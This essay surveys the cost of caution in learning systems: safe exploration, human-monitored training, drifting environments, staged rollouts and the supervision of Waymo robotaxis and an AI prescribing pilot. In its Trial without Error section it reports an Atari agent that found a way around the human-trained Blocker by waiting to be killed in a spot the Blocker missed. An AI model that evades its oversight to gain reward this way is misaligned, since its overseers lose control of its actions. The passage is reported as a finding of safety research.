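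The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the real world a probability of 1 in 1,000, and gives the disastrous version a hundredth of that. To keep the lifetime risk below 1%, it has to consider worlds that cover 99.99999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor takes every action could make the real world much more probable from the outset. If that period raised the real world's probability to a half and left the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged, covering 99.995% would be enough. More mentor labour at the start allows the agent to be less pessimistic later.

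The guarantee applies equally to good events, so an agent that avoids unprecedented disasters may also never try an unprecedented improvement. It can still learn to do familiar things better. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For rich sets of worlds, nobody can carry out the agent's calculations in practice.

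An agent with no mentor to ask may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can either abstain, which earns zero, or carry out a task that might go arbitrarily badly. It acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The average loss from caution therefore fades here too, but the loss is missed reward instead of a mentor's time.

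### Watching instead of answering

An agent that can't tell when it is in danger can't know when to ask for help, so someone has to watch it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how much human labour this takes in three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

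| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold to 1 in 10,000 frames, which still means about 100 deaths in a million frames.

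Road Runner was harder partly because the agent had a reason to get around the Blocker. It could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker seemed to work for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, which the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

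In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, human labour was a one-time cost because the person could stop watching after a few hours, but running the Blocker was a recurring cost for as long as the agent kept learning. When they penalised agents for catastrophes without blocking them, the catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 episodes while it kept learning. This fell to 0.3 when they switched off learning, and to zero when they also stopped the agent from choosing actions at random.

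The same Blocker also worked for other Pong agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes. Developers who try several agents on one task could therefore use the same human labour for all of them.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken about 110 days of watching. A safer agent can therefore need more supervision, because the people training its Blocker see so few mistakes.

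Human labour also increases if dangers appear late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching all those frames would take a person at least a year. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years, day and night.

They suggest having the agent either look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or call the person only when it approaches an unfamiliar region. The second method is safe only if the rule for calling never misses a new kind of danger. Cohen and Hutter also warn that people relied on to step in may not recognise that a series of actions is leading to disaster, even if they would never act that way themselves.

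More recent work automates the decision to step in. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns alongside a robot's control policy and decides when to take over, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person remains on hand as a final safeguard.

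## What happens to the cost when the world keeps changing?

Cautious exploration can end after a limited number of trials if the world stays fixed, but an agent has to repeat some of those trials when the world changes. If the change continues at a steady rate, the cost of caution can too.

### A safe region that only grows

SafeOpt is a method for tuning a machine without trying dangerous settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to robots whose safety limits are separate from their performance goals. The method starts from settings that engineers know are safe. After each trial, a statistical model estimates each setting's safety and performance, with a margin of error.

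The model assumes that similar settings behave similarly. For example, if one setting clears the safety limit by at least 0.3, and safety changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between settings, every setting within 0.3 of it is also safe. The algorithm looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might show that more settings are safe, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

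The safe region never shrinks because, for each setting, the algorithm keeps only the values that fall within both the old margin of error and the new one. The lowest plausible safety value can therefore rise but never fall. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses the same technique.

The region can't grow forever either, because the theory considers a finite list of settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that within a limited number of trials, either the region gains a setting or the uncertainty about every useful setting falls to a chosen tolerance. With 100 settings, one known to be safe, the region can grow at most 99 times. So the number of trials has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the machine runs afterwards. On a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, the method tuned two control parameters in 30 trials, all of them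 safe.

Exploration is therefore a one-time cost, although it can leave a permanent loss. The agent may never reach a better safe setting if the only way there from the starting settings is through unsafe ones.

Some changes barely weaken this result. If the agent can measure what has changed, such as a robot's battery level, it can reuse what it learned the last time the battery was at that level. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved guarantees for this case, assuming the agent knows at least one safe setting for every condition it meets. Wear, changing tastes or a new software version can create conditions that the agent has never met and can't measure.

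### How much reward does change cost?

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total amount of change with a variation budget, V. The largest change in any option's average reward at each step, summed over the run, must not exceed V. If one Zonlex page falls from 0.6 to 0.4, that uses 0.2 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. Regret now means the reward lost by not choosing the best option at each step.

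For K options, Besbes and colleagues proved that every learner has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The proof divides the run into blocks. In each block, one option chosen at random is slightly better than the others. Suppose the run lasts a million steps, V is 1, and K and all constants are set to one. In a block of 10,000 steps, random variation can hide an advantage of 0.01, so the agent can't reliably find the better option before the block ends. It loses about 100 per block, or 10,000 over the 100 blocks. Nothing it learns in one block helps in the next, because the better option is chosen independently each time. The 100 changes of 0.01 add up to 1, which is the whole budget V.

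An agent can miss an advantage of about 1/√m throughout a block of m steps, which adds regret of about √m per block and T/√m over a run of T steps. Shorter blocks cause more regret but require more variation, about T/m^(3/2) in total. If total variation is limited to V, the shortest possible blocks have (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which gives regret of order V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The table applies this formula to three budgets, again with K and all constants set to one. The average per step is in brackets.

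| Variation budget (V) | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 464 (0.046) | 10,000 (0.01) | 215,443 (0.0022) |
| Square root of T | 2,154 (0.22) | 100,000 (0.1) | 4.6 million (0.046) |
| T/1,000 | 1,000 (0.1) | 100,000 (0.1) | 10 million (0.1) |

When the total drift V grows in proportion to the number of steps T, so does the regret, and the average loss per step never falls. This loss scales with the cube root of the drift per step, so even slow drift causes considerable loss. A drift of 0.001 per step causes a loss of about 0.1 per step, and a drift a thousand times slower still causes a loss of about 0.01.

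Besbes and colleagues' algorithm, Rexp3, nearly matches the lower bound by discarding, at fixed intervals, everything it has learned. This increases random error but removes old observations that may be out of date. In simulations with two options, the algorithm's regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when V was fixed, close to the predicted T^(2/3), and in proportion to T when V grew as T^0.9.

Rexp3 needs the value of V to set the interval. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) designed a learner for a related problem that isn't given V and instead tries different limits on how much past data to use. Its regret bound grows as V^(1/4) × T^(3/4). For a million steps and a V of 1, that is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for Rexp3, ignoring other factors.

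### How much of this is due to caution?

These bounds apply even to agents with no safety requirement, so the minimum regret they set isn't part of the cost of caution. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that constrained problems include unconstrained ones as a special case, so the same minimum applies to safe learners. This doesn't show how much more regret safe learners incur.

We can roughly estimate the total cost of caution when the world changes abruptly. Suppose safe learning costs C more than unrestricted learning, and the agent has to start again after each of S changes. The total is then (S + 1) × C. If C is 500 and there are three changes, the total is 2,000 however long the agent runs, so caution is still a one-time cost. If the world changes every 50,000 steps, the total is 10,000 after a million steps and a million after 100 million steps. Caution is then a recurring cost, equal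 to 1% of the number of steps, T. If the number of changes grows only with the square root of T, the average cost per step falls toward zero.

The estimate assumes that each change makes all earlier evidence worthless, so an agent that can keep some of its knowledge gives up less. It also assumes that the agent finishes relearning before the next change. An agent that can't may do better to stay on its baseline and stop exploring.

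### Options that improve unseen

A learning agent needs less experimentation when its measurements are precise, but it still has to keep checking. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved this for rewards with little or no random noise. Suppose a single visitor revealed a page's exact value. If those values never changed, Zonlex could show each of its five pages once and then stop experimenting. But if they do change, a page that it no longer shows may have become the best, and Zonlex couldn't tell from the current page's earnings.

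Suppose the current page earns 0.5 and each of the other four earns 0.4, but one of the four may jump to 0.6 at an unknown time. Zonlex shows a randomly chosen alternative to a small share of its visitors. The table gives the result over a million visitors.

| Visitors used for checks | Clicks lost to checks if nothing changes | Average further loss before Zonlex finds the better page |
| --- | --- | --- |
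| 1 in 500 | 200 | up to 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | up to 4,000 |
| None | 0 | up to 100,000 |

Zhang proved that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. An agent therefore can't keep its checking to a one-time cost and also guarantee a loss of only about √T after a change. When the horizon T is known, the total cost of checking at the best rate grows with √T, so it is a fading cost.

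An agent can sometimes skip repeated checks if it knows that change is limited. If Zonlex knew that no page's value could move by more than 0.04 in total, it could drop all four alternatives after one look. Even if one rose to 0.44 and the current page fell to 0.46, the current page would still be better.

Some agents also have to ration their observations. In *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), the agent can look up the reward for its choice only a fixed number of times during the run.

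An unrestricted learner needs these checks too, so they add to the cost of caution only if the safety rule makes them harder to do. Zonlex's 10% rule hardly does. If the old page still earns 0.5, showing one visitor in 500 a worthless page uses up 0.45 of the budget, while showing the old page to the other 499 adds about 25. A limit on every step is much more restrictive, because the agent can't try an unused option even once if it may have become dangerous. It has to rely on evidence from similar options.

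### Letting evidence expire

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, adapted SafeOpt to a changing world. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs an upper limit on how much any setting's safety can change in one step. At each step, it widens the old margins of error by that amount, then combines them with new evidence. It also keeps an extra margin for any change before the next step.

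Suppose a setting clears the safety limit by at least 0.3, and that margin can change by at most 0.01 per step. Without new evidence, the agent can count on the setting staying safe for only about 30 steps. The safe region can therefore shrink, and if no settings remain in it, the algorithm stops.

Li and colleagues tested TVSafeOpt on a simulated station with three gas compressors, where demand and wear changed over time. Its safe region contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but it also covered 40.0% less of the settings that were safe. Its regret was 74.9% higher. SafeOpt is also a safe learner, though it assumes a fixed world, so that figure doesn't measure the reward lost to caution. Some of SafeOpt's extra reward may also have come from settings that were no longer safe. In a simpler artificial problem, TVSafeOpt's regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's, probably because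 outdated evidence also led SafeOpt to misjudge which settings were most rewarding.

The proof of safety covers continuing change, but the proof that the agent finds a nearly optimal setting applies only once the problem stops changing. How fast the problem can change is hard to estimate in practice, so Li and colleagues offer a version that relies on the statistical model instead.

### Starting again after an alarm

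An agent can also trust its evidence until a new measurement conflicts with it. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) presents such an agent, called ETSO. After each flight, ETSO compares the measured performance with its model's prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it discards its old data, returns to a reliable backup controller and starts exploring again.

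In one simulated test, the researchers changed a quadcopter's lower-level controller partway through each run. With a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring, the quadcopter crashed in all 50 runs. It didn't crash with ETSO, or with a version of SafeOpt that stopped exploring after 15 flights. On real quadcopters, where the change was larger, both versions of SafeOpt led to crashes in two of ten runs, while ETSO led to none. When a new flight path barely affected performance, ETSO didn't restart, so it avoided relearning.

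In the simulations, ETSO explored for up to 15 flights after a restart. If a major change came every 30 flights, it would spend about half of all flights exploring, for as long as it ran. With a change every 3,000 flights, the share would be about 0.5%.

The safety guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The backup controller is safe in every condition.
- Changes are at least a minimum time apart.
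- Every change that matters for performance triggers the alarm.
- The settings in use when a change happens don't cause an immediate crash.

The agent restarts needlessly if the alarm's threshold is too low and misses changes if it is too high. In theory, the threshold has to rise over time to keep the total chance of a false alarm small over an unlimited run, just as keeping the lifetime risk of disaster small requires smaller and smaller risks at each step. But a rising threshold makes later changes harder to detect, so Holzapfel and colleagues used a lower one in their experiments.

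### When the safety limits change too

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 result that if the constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round, no learner can guarantee that both its regret and its violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. An attacker who adapts to each safeguard might cause such changes.

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, obtained guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes by limiting the total change. Rewards, safety signals and the workings of the environment may all vary between episodes, and the agent restarts its estimates at regular intervals. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, one version has regret and total violation of at most the order of

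K^(2/3) × B^(1/3)/γ,

where K is now the number of episodes and B the total variation, including changes in the best policy. The slack γ is the amount by which at least one policy clears the limit in every episode.

This bound grows with the length of the run, K, and the amount of change, B, at the same rate as the minimum regret for learners with no safety requirement. Caution multiplies the bound by 1/γ, where γ is the slack, so a slack of 0.1 makes it ten times larger. If B is proportional to K, the bound is too, and caution could keep adding loss throughout the run. Because this is an upper bound, the real loss may be smaller.

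Change also weakens the safety guarantee. In a fixed world, OptPess-LP could keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode. Ding and Lavaei's guarantee for a changing world limits only the total violation, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't allow such offsetting. Over T episodes, the agent's regret and total violation are both of order √T plus the corruption, which is how far the average rewards and safety costs are from the closest set of fixed values, summed over all episodes.

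A lasting change counts once toward a variation budget, but it counts toward corruption in every episode it lasts. If one average shifts by 0.2 halfway through a run of T episodes and stays there, it uses 0.2 of the variation budget but adds 0.1 × T to the corruption. If the shift instead lasts for only 1,000 episodes out of a million, the corruption is 200, which is small next to a √T of 1,000. Stradi and colleagues' guarantee is therefore most useful for brief disturbances. Its regret isn't directly comparable with Ding and Lavaei's because the two use different benchmarks. Ding and Lavaei's benchmark is the best safe policy for each episode, which is generally harder to match than a single fixed policy. But Stradi and colleagues' fixed policy has to respect the limits only on average, so it can earn much more than one that respects them in every episode.

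### Constant checking or an alarm?

The methods differ in what they cost when nothing changes and in what the designer has to know about change.

| Method | Cost while nothing changes | Assumption about change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restarts at fixed intervals | Relearning after every restart | A known limit on total change over the run |
| A safety margin at every step (TVSafeOpt) | Fewer settings to choose from | A known limit on change per step |
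| Random checks of unused options | Reward lost on each check | In the Zonlex example, one jump that a single look reveals |
| Restarts after an alarm (ETSO) | Monitoring and occasional false alarms | Relevant changes show up in performance, and the current settings survive them |

An agent that takes constant precautions doesn't have to notice a change to stay safe, but it gives up reward even if the world never changes again. If the agent instead relies on an alarm to detect changes, most of the cost depends on how many changes occur. Apart from monitoring and false alarms, the cost is one-time if the changes stop and recurring if they continue at a steady rate.

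An alarm needs time to distinguish a real change from bad luck. If measurements typically vary by about 1, the agent needs roughly 100 of them to notice a fall of 0.1 and 10,000 to notice a fall of 0.01. Zonlex can wait, because a few hundred disappointing visitors do little harm. A quadcopter that crashes on its first flight after a change cannot relearn, so it needs a margin large enough to cover any change that could happen between two flights.

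## Does a staged rollout ever finish?

Developers also change their own products, and an update can do harm even if nothing else changes. Many companies therefore use a staged rollout. They give the new version to a small share of users, check the results and then increase the share. Each rollout usually finishes within days or weeks, so its cost is one-time. But a company that keeps updating its product incurs that cost again with every release, and some safeguards stay in place after everyone has the new version.

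### What a slow release gives up

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example schedule in which a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next four. Suppose Zonlex has 10,000 visitors a day and follows this schedule for an update that adds 0.1 clicks per visitor. Over the first four days, it withholds the update from 99%, 95%, 80% and 50% of visitors. That is 32,400 visitors in total, so Zonlex misses 3,240 clicks.

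Now suppose the update loses 0.1 clicks per visitor and Zonlex needs a day to notice. An immediate release loses 1,000 clicks in that time, while the staged release loses 10.

Most of this advantage comes from having time to react. If results from 100 visitors revealed the problem right away, an immediate release would collect them in about 15 minutes, and Zonlex could switch the update off with little harm done. Staging helps most when the harm takes a while to show or when nobody is reading the results.

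Faults also take longer to find in a small release. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) model a company with 50 testers and 10,000 users in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that faults are found at a rate proportional to the number of people using the software. A fault that the testers would take 200 days to find then appears after 10 days in a release to 10% of users and after one day in a full release. But in the smaller release, the fault affects only a tenth as many users while engineers fix it. A company therefore may not be able to minimize both delay and disruption, and has to decide which matters more.

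### A budget for harm

A fixed schedule doesn't change with what the company learns during the rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that recalculates the size of the release at every stage. The company first chooses a harm budget, the most it is willing to lose over the whole rollout, and a tolerance, the chance it accepts of exceeding that budget.

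Harm here means the difference between how users fare with the new version and how they would have fared with the old one, summed over everyone who gets the new version. Gains count too, so a good stage can make up for a bad one, as under Zonlex's 10% rule. The company can't observe this difference directly, because nobody uses both versions at once. At each stage, the algorithm does the following:

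1. It compares users who have the new version with users who don't, and estimates the average difference and its margin of error.
2. It estimates how much of the budget is left.
3. It finds the largest group for which the chance of overspending stays within the risk allowed for this stage.
4. It releases the new version to that group, or to nobody if even the smallest group is too risky.

The group never exceeds half of the users, since an even split gives the most precise comparison.

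The overall tolerance determines the risk allowed at each stage. If each of ten stages has a risk Δ of going over budget, the chance that all ten stay within budget is (1 − Δ)^10. For an overall tolerance of 5%, this has to equal 0.95, so Δ is about 0.51%. With 100 stages, Δ is about 0.051%.

In a rollout with no planned end, the risk per stage has to keep shrinking. Li and colleagues suggest a risk of (γ/t)² at stage t, with γ chosen so that the combined risk over all stages equals the tolerance. For a 5% tolerance, γ is about 0.176. The table also shows the safety margin each risk requires, in standard deviations, if errors are normally distributed.

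| How the 5% is split | Risk allowed at the stage | Safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over 10 stages | 0.51% | 2.57 |
| Evenly over 100 stages | 0.051% | 3.28 |
| Endless run, stage 1 | 3.1% | 1.87 |
| Endless run, stage 10 | 0.03% | 3.42 |
| Endless run, stage 100 | 0.0003% | 4.52 |

In the endless rollout, the permitted risk falls 10,000-fold between stage 1 and stage 100, but the safety margin grows by a factor of only about 2.4. An endless rollout therefore doesn't have to stall, as long as the company's estimates keep improving.

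Li and colleagues' simulations had ten stages of 500 users each. With a harm budget of 500 points, a 5% tolerance and almost no prior knowledge of the update, their formulas allow only 13 users in the first group. The second group can have about 205 users if those 13 do about as well as everyone else, and the maximum of 250 if they do 1 point better on average. If they do 1 point worse, the second group can still have about 140, because the expected loss from both groups is about 150 points, which leaves the rest of the budget as a margin for error.

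Larger budgets and tolerances generally led to faster releases. In one scenario, where the new version was harmful at first but improved during the rollout, a small budget could keep the release from ever reaching half of the users. Saving some of the budget or tolerance for later stages sped up the release, because more was left when the new version became useful.

Li and colleagues also recreated a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual records were private. LinkedIn's data scientists chose their schedule without a specific budget in mind, but it roughly matched what the algorithm does when it saves part of its budget for later.

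The algorithm was more cautious than necessary. With a tolerance of 5%, it exceeded its budget in only about 1.2% of 5,000 simulated releases, and this rate hardly changed across four kinds of user data. It probably released the update more slowly than the company's tolerance required. But when the update became more harmful at every stage, the algorithm exceeded its budget too often, because it based its estimates for each stage on earlier ones. SafeOpt had the same weakness when its environment changed.

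### Watching for trouble during a release

The framework by Zhao and colleagues, who worked at Uber, separates the decision to stop a release from the decision to expand it. To decide when to stop, it compares users with and without the feature every hour. An ordinary statistical test would raise too many false alarms if checked 168 times a week, so they use a sequential test, whose margin of error is wide enough to stay valid however often anyone looks. They also correct for people who use the app repeatedly, since ten visits from one person are weaker evidence than one visit each from ten people.

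If the test raises no alarm, the feature may be harmless, or too few people may have used it for the test to detect harm. A separate rule therefore sets how fast the rollout expands. Zhao and colleagues compared a slow and a fast fixed schedule with two rules that adapt to the data. The power-based rule sets the number of users to what the test needs to detect a change of a chosen size. The risk-based rule expands the rollout as fast as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding a loss limit at about 10%.

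They tried each rule 200 times on real data from a harmless feature, and 200 times after adding an artificial change that averaged 5%.

| Expansion rule | Hours to full release, harmless feature | Hours to detection, harmful feature | Harmful releases over the loss limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow fixed schedule | 67 | 58 | 12% |
| Fast fixed schedule | 63 | 52 | 22% |
| Power-based | 60 | 54 | 14% |
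| Risk-based | 52 | 44 | 12% |

The fast schedule finished only four hours sooner than the slow one but exceeded the loss limit almost twice as often. The risk-based rule saved 15 hours without exceeding the limit any more often than the slow schedule. A company can therefore reduce the delay from caution by making better use of its data. Zhao and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking.

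### How many stages does learning need?

Somebody has to review the results after each stage, so adding stages also adds work. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Batched bandit problems*, with clinical trials in mind. Doctors in these trials treat patients in groups because they can't wait for each patient's result before treating the next.

Their method gives two treatments to equal numbers of patients in each batch. If one treatment turns out to be clearly better, all later patients receive it. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the one with the higher average so far. With M batches, the worst-case regret is of order

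T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

apart from logarithms. The table applies this formula with all constants set to one.

| Batches | 10,000 patients | 1 million | 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 464 | 10,000 | 215,443 |
| 3 | 193 | 2,683 | 37,276 |
| 4 | 136 | 1,585 | 18,478 |
| 5 | 116 | 1,250 | 13,460 |
| No limit | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For a million patients, five batches bring the regret to within 25% of what a method could achieve by updating after every patient. The batches have to start small and grow quickly, much like the stages of a rollout. With three batches, the first has about 2,700 patients, the second about 136,000 and the last the rest.

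Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to more than two options and proved that an agent gains almost nothing by choosing the batch sizes as it goes. The number of batches it needs for this worst-case guarantee grows with log log T, which rises only from 2.2 to 2.9 between 10,000 patients and 100 million. To do as well as possible on easier problems, where one option is clearly better, it needs more batches, up to the order of log T. Batches beyond that can reduce regret by no more than a constant factor, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019).

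The reviews are therefore a one-time cost, provided the options don't change. These theorems limit the total regret but not the harm along the way. Half of the patients in the first batch get the worse treatment, however bad it is. A company with a limit on acceptable harm may need a smaller first stage and more stages overall.

### Updates that keep coming

Li and colleagues point out that some companies release thousands of features a year. Suppose a company has made N(T) releases by time T. If caution costs c per release, and whatever safeguards remain after full release cost s per step, the price of caution is

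C(T) = c × N(T) + s × T.

If Zonlex releases one good update and then stops, c × N(T) stays at 3,240 clicks. If it releases one like it every month, each rollout still finishes, but Zonlex misses about 39,000 clicks a year for as long as the monthly releases continue.

The risks also add up across releases, so a company that wants to keep its overall risk at 5% has to divide that 5% among the releases.

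The cost s exists even if the updates stop. It includes monitoring and the staff who respond to alarms. It can also include the benefits lost by keeping some users on the old version for comparison. If Zonlex keeps 1% of visitors on the old page so that it can spot later problems, it loses 10 clicks a day for as long as it does this.

### From a driver in every car to a remote assistant

Robotaxi companies expand by city and type of road, and they also withdraw human supervision in stages. They began with a safety driver in each car, who was supposed to take over before a mistake caused a crash. Safety drivers did not always prevent crashes, and an Uber test vehicle with one on board was involved in a fatal crash in 2018.

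Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported that its first million miles without a human driver included two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. By October 2026, the company was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas and preparing to enter another dozen cities, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

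The cars still have human help. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a request to a remote assistant, who gives advice but doesn't drive. Waymo (2026) stated that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that level, assistants are on duty for about 11,800 hours a week, during which the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides. Each ride therefore takes less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average, whereas a safety driver has to be there for the whole ride.

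The labour needed per ride has fallen greatly but hasn't disappeared. If one assistant could support 430 vehicles, labour per ride would fall by another 90%, but every ride would still need some. It would approach zero only if the number of vehicles per assistant kept rising without limit.

Outsiders can't tell whether it is on such a path. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff step in, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, a higher ratio of vehicles to assistants could mean the cars need less help or each assistant is busier. Waymo's fleet has also grown by about half since February, so the ratio may have changed.

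Expansion can create new demand for help. As Waymo enters more cities, its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Senator Markey's office argues that a driverless car needs much stricter remote-assistance safeguards than one with a human backup on board. Removing the driver therefore shifts some of the supervision to the remote service.

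### How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) found that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The Waymo safety dashboard lists the first reduction as 47 fewer crashes, which implies that the cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50.

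With only three crashes, luck could have played a part. Even if the true average were nearly nine crashes over the same distance, a count of three would be plausible. The reduction would then be about 82%, which is still large. The comparison is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a fleet would need. If a fleet drives m miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/m per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years,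 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, they would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 42 years to drive 8.8 billion.

These calculations assume that the software stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing it. Suppose Waymo released a new version every eight weeks and had to start collecting evidence from zero each time. Each version would drive about 32 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, we could conclude only that the death rate was below 9.4 per 100 million miles, and that limit is almost nine times the human rate.

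In practice, miles driven by earlier versions still count for something, because successive versions have much in common and engineers can test a new one on recorded situations. Engineers have to judge how much the old evidence counts, just as a learning agent has to judge how quickly its data goes out of date. Testing for common harms also takes far fewer miles than testing for rare ones. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet has to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it causes no more injuries than human drivers, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in a week. Engineers can therefore show quickly that a new version doesn't cause frequent injuries, but the version may be obsolete before anyone can tell whether it causes rare deaths.

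Even an update meant to improve safety needs new evidence. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the change had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date when Waymo said all its cars had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

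### When a rollout goes backwards

A staged rollout can also return to an earlier stage. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

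A similar problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and still had no permanent fix by the end of November. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already corrected that problem with new software.

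A rollout by city and type of road doesn't limit this kind of harm the way a release to 1% of users does, because a faulty version can still be on every car. A software fix can also reach every car, but until Waymo has one, it has to withdraw service wherever the fault matters, which in this case means losing its freeway trips. The lost trips are a one-time cost if the fix works and a recurring one if new faults keep forcing Waymo to withdraw service.

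Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If extra caution had made Waymo reach that scale a year later, about 46 more such crashes would have happened. This assumes that a faster expansion would have been just as safe, and the recalls give some reason to doubt that.

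### Reviewing an AI's prescriptions

A small medical pilot combines reviews that end with one that doesn't. In October 2026, Utah began to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The human checks become lighter as the number of patients grows:

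- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The rule that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths applies here. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 patients without one, it is probably below 0.6%. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 could easily go unnoticed in both stages. That may be acceptable for acne, especially since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. That limit stays in place as the reviews become lighter, and while it lasts, the AI can't prescribe anything stronger to patients who need it.

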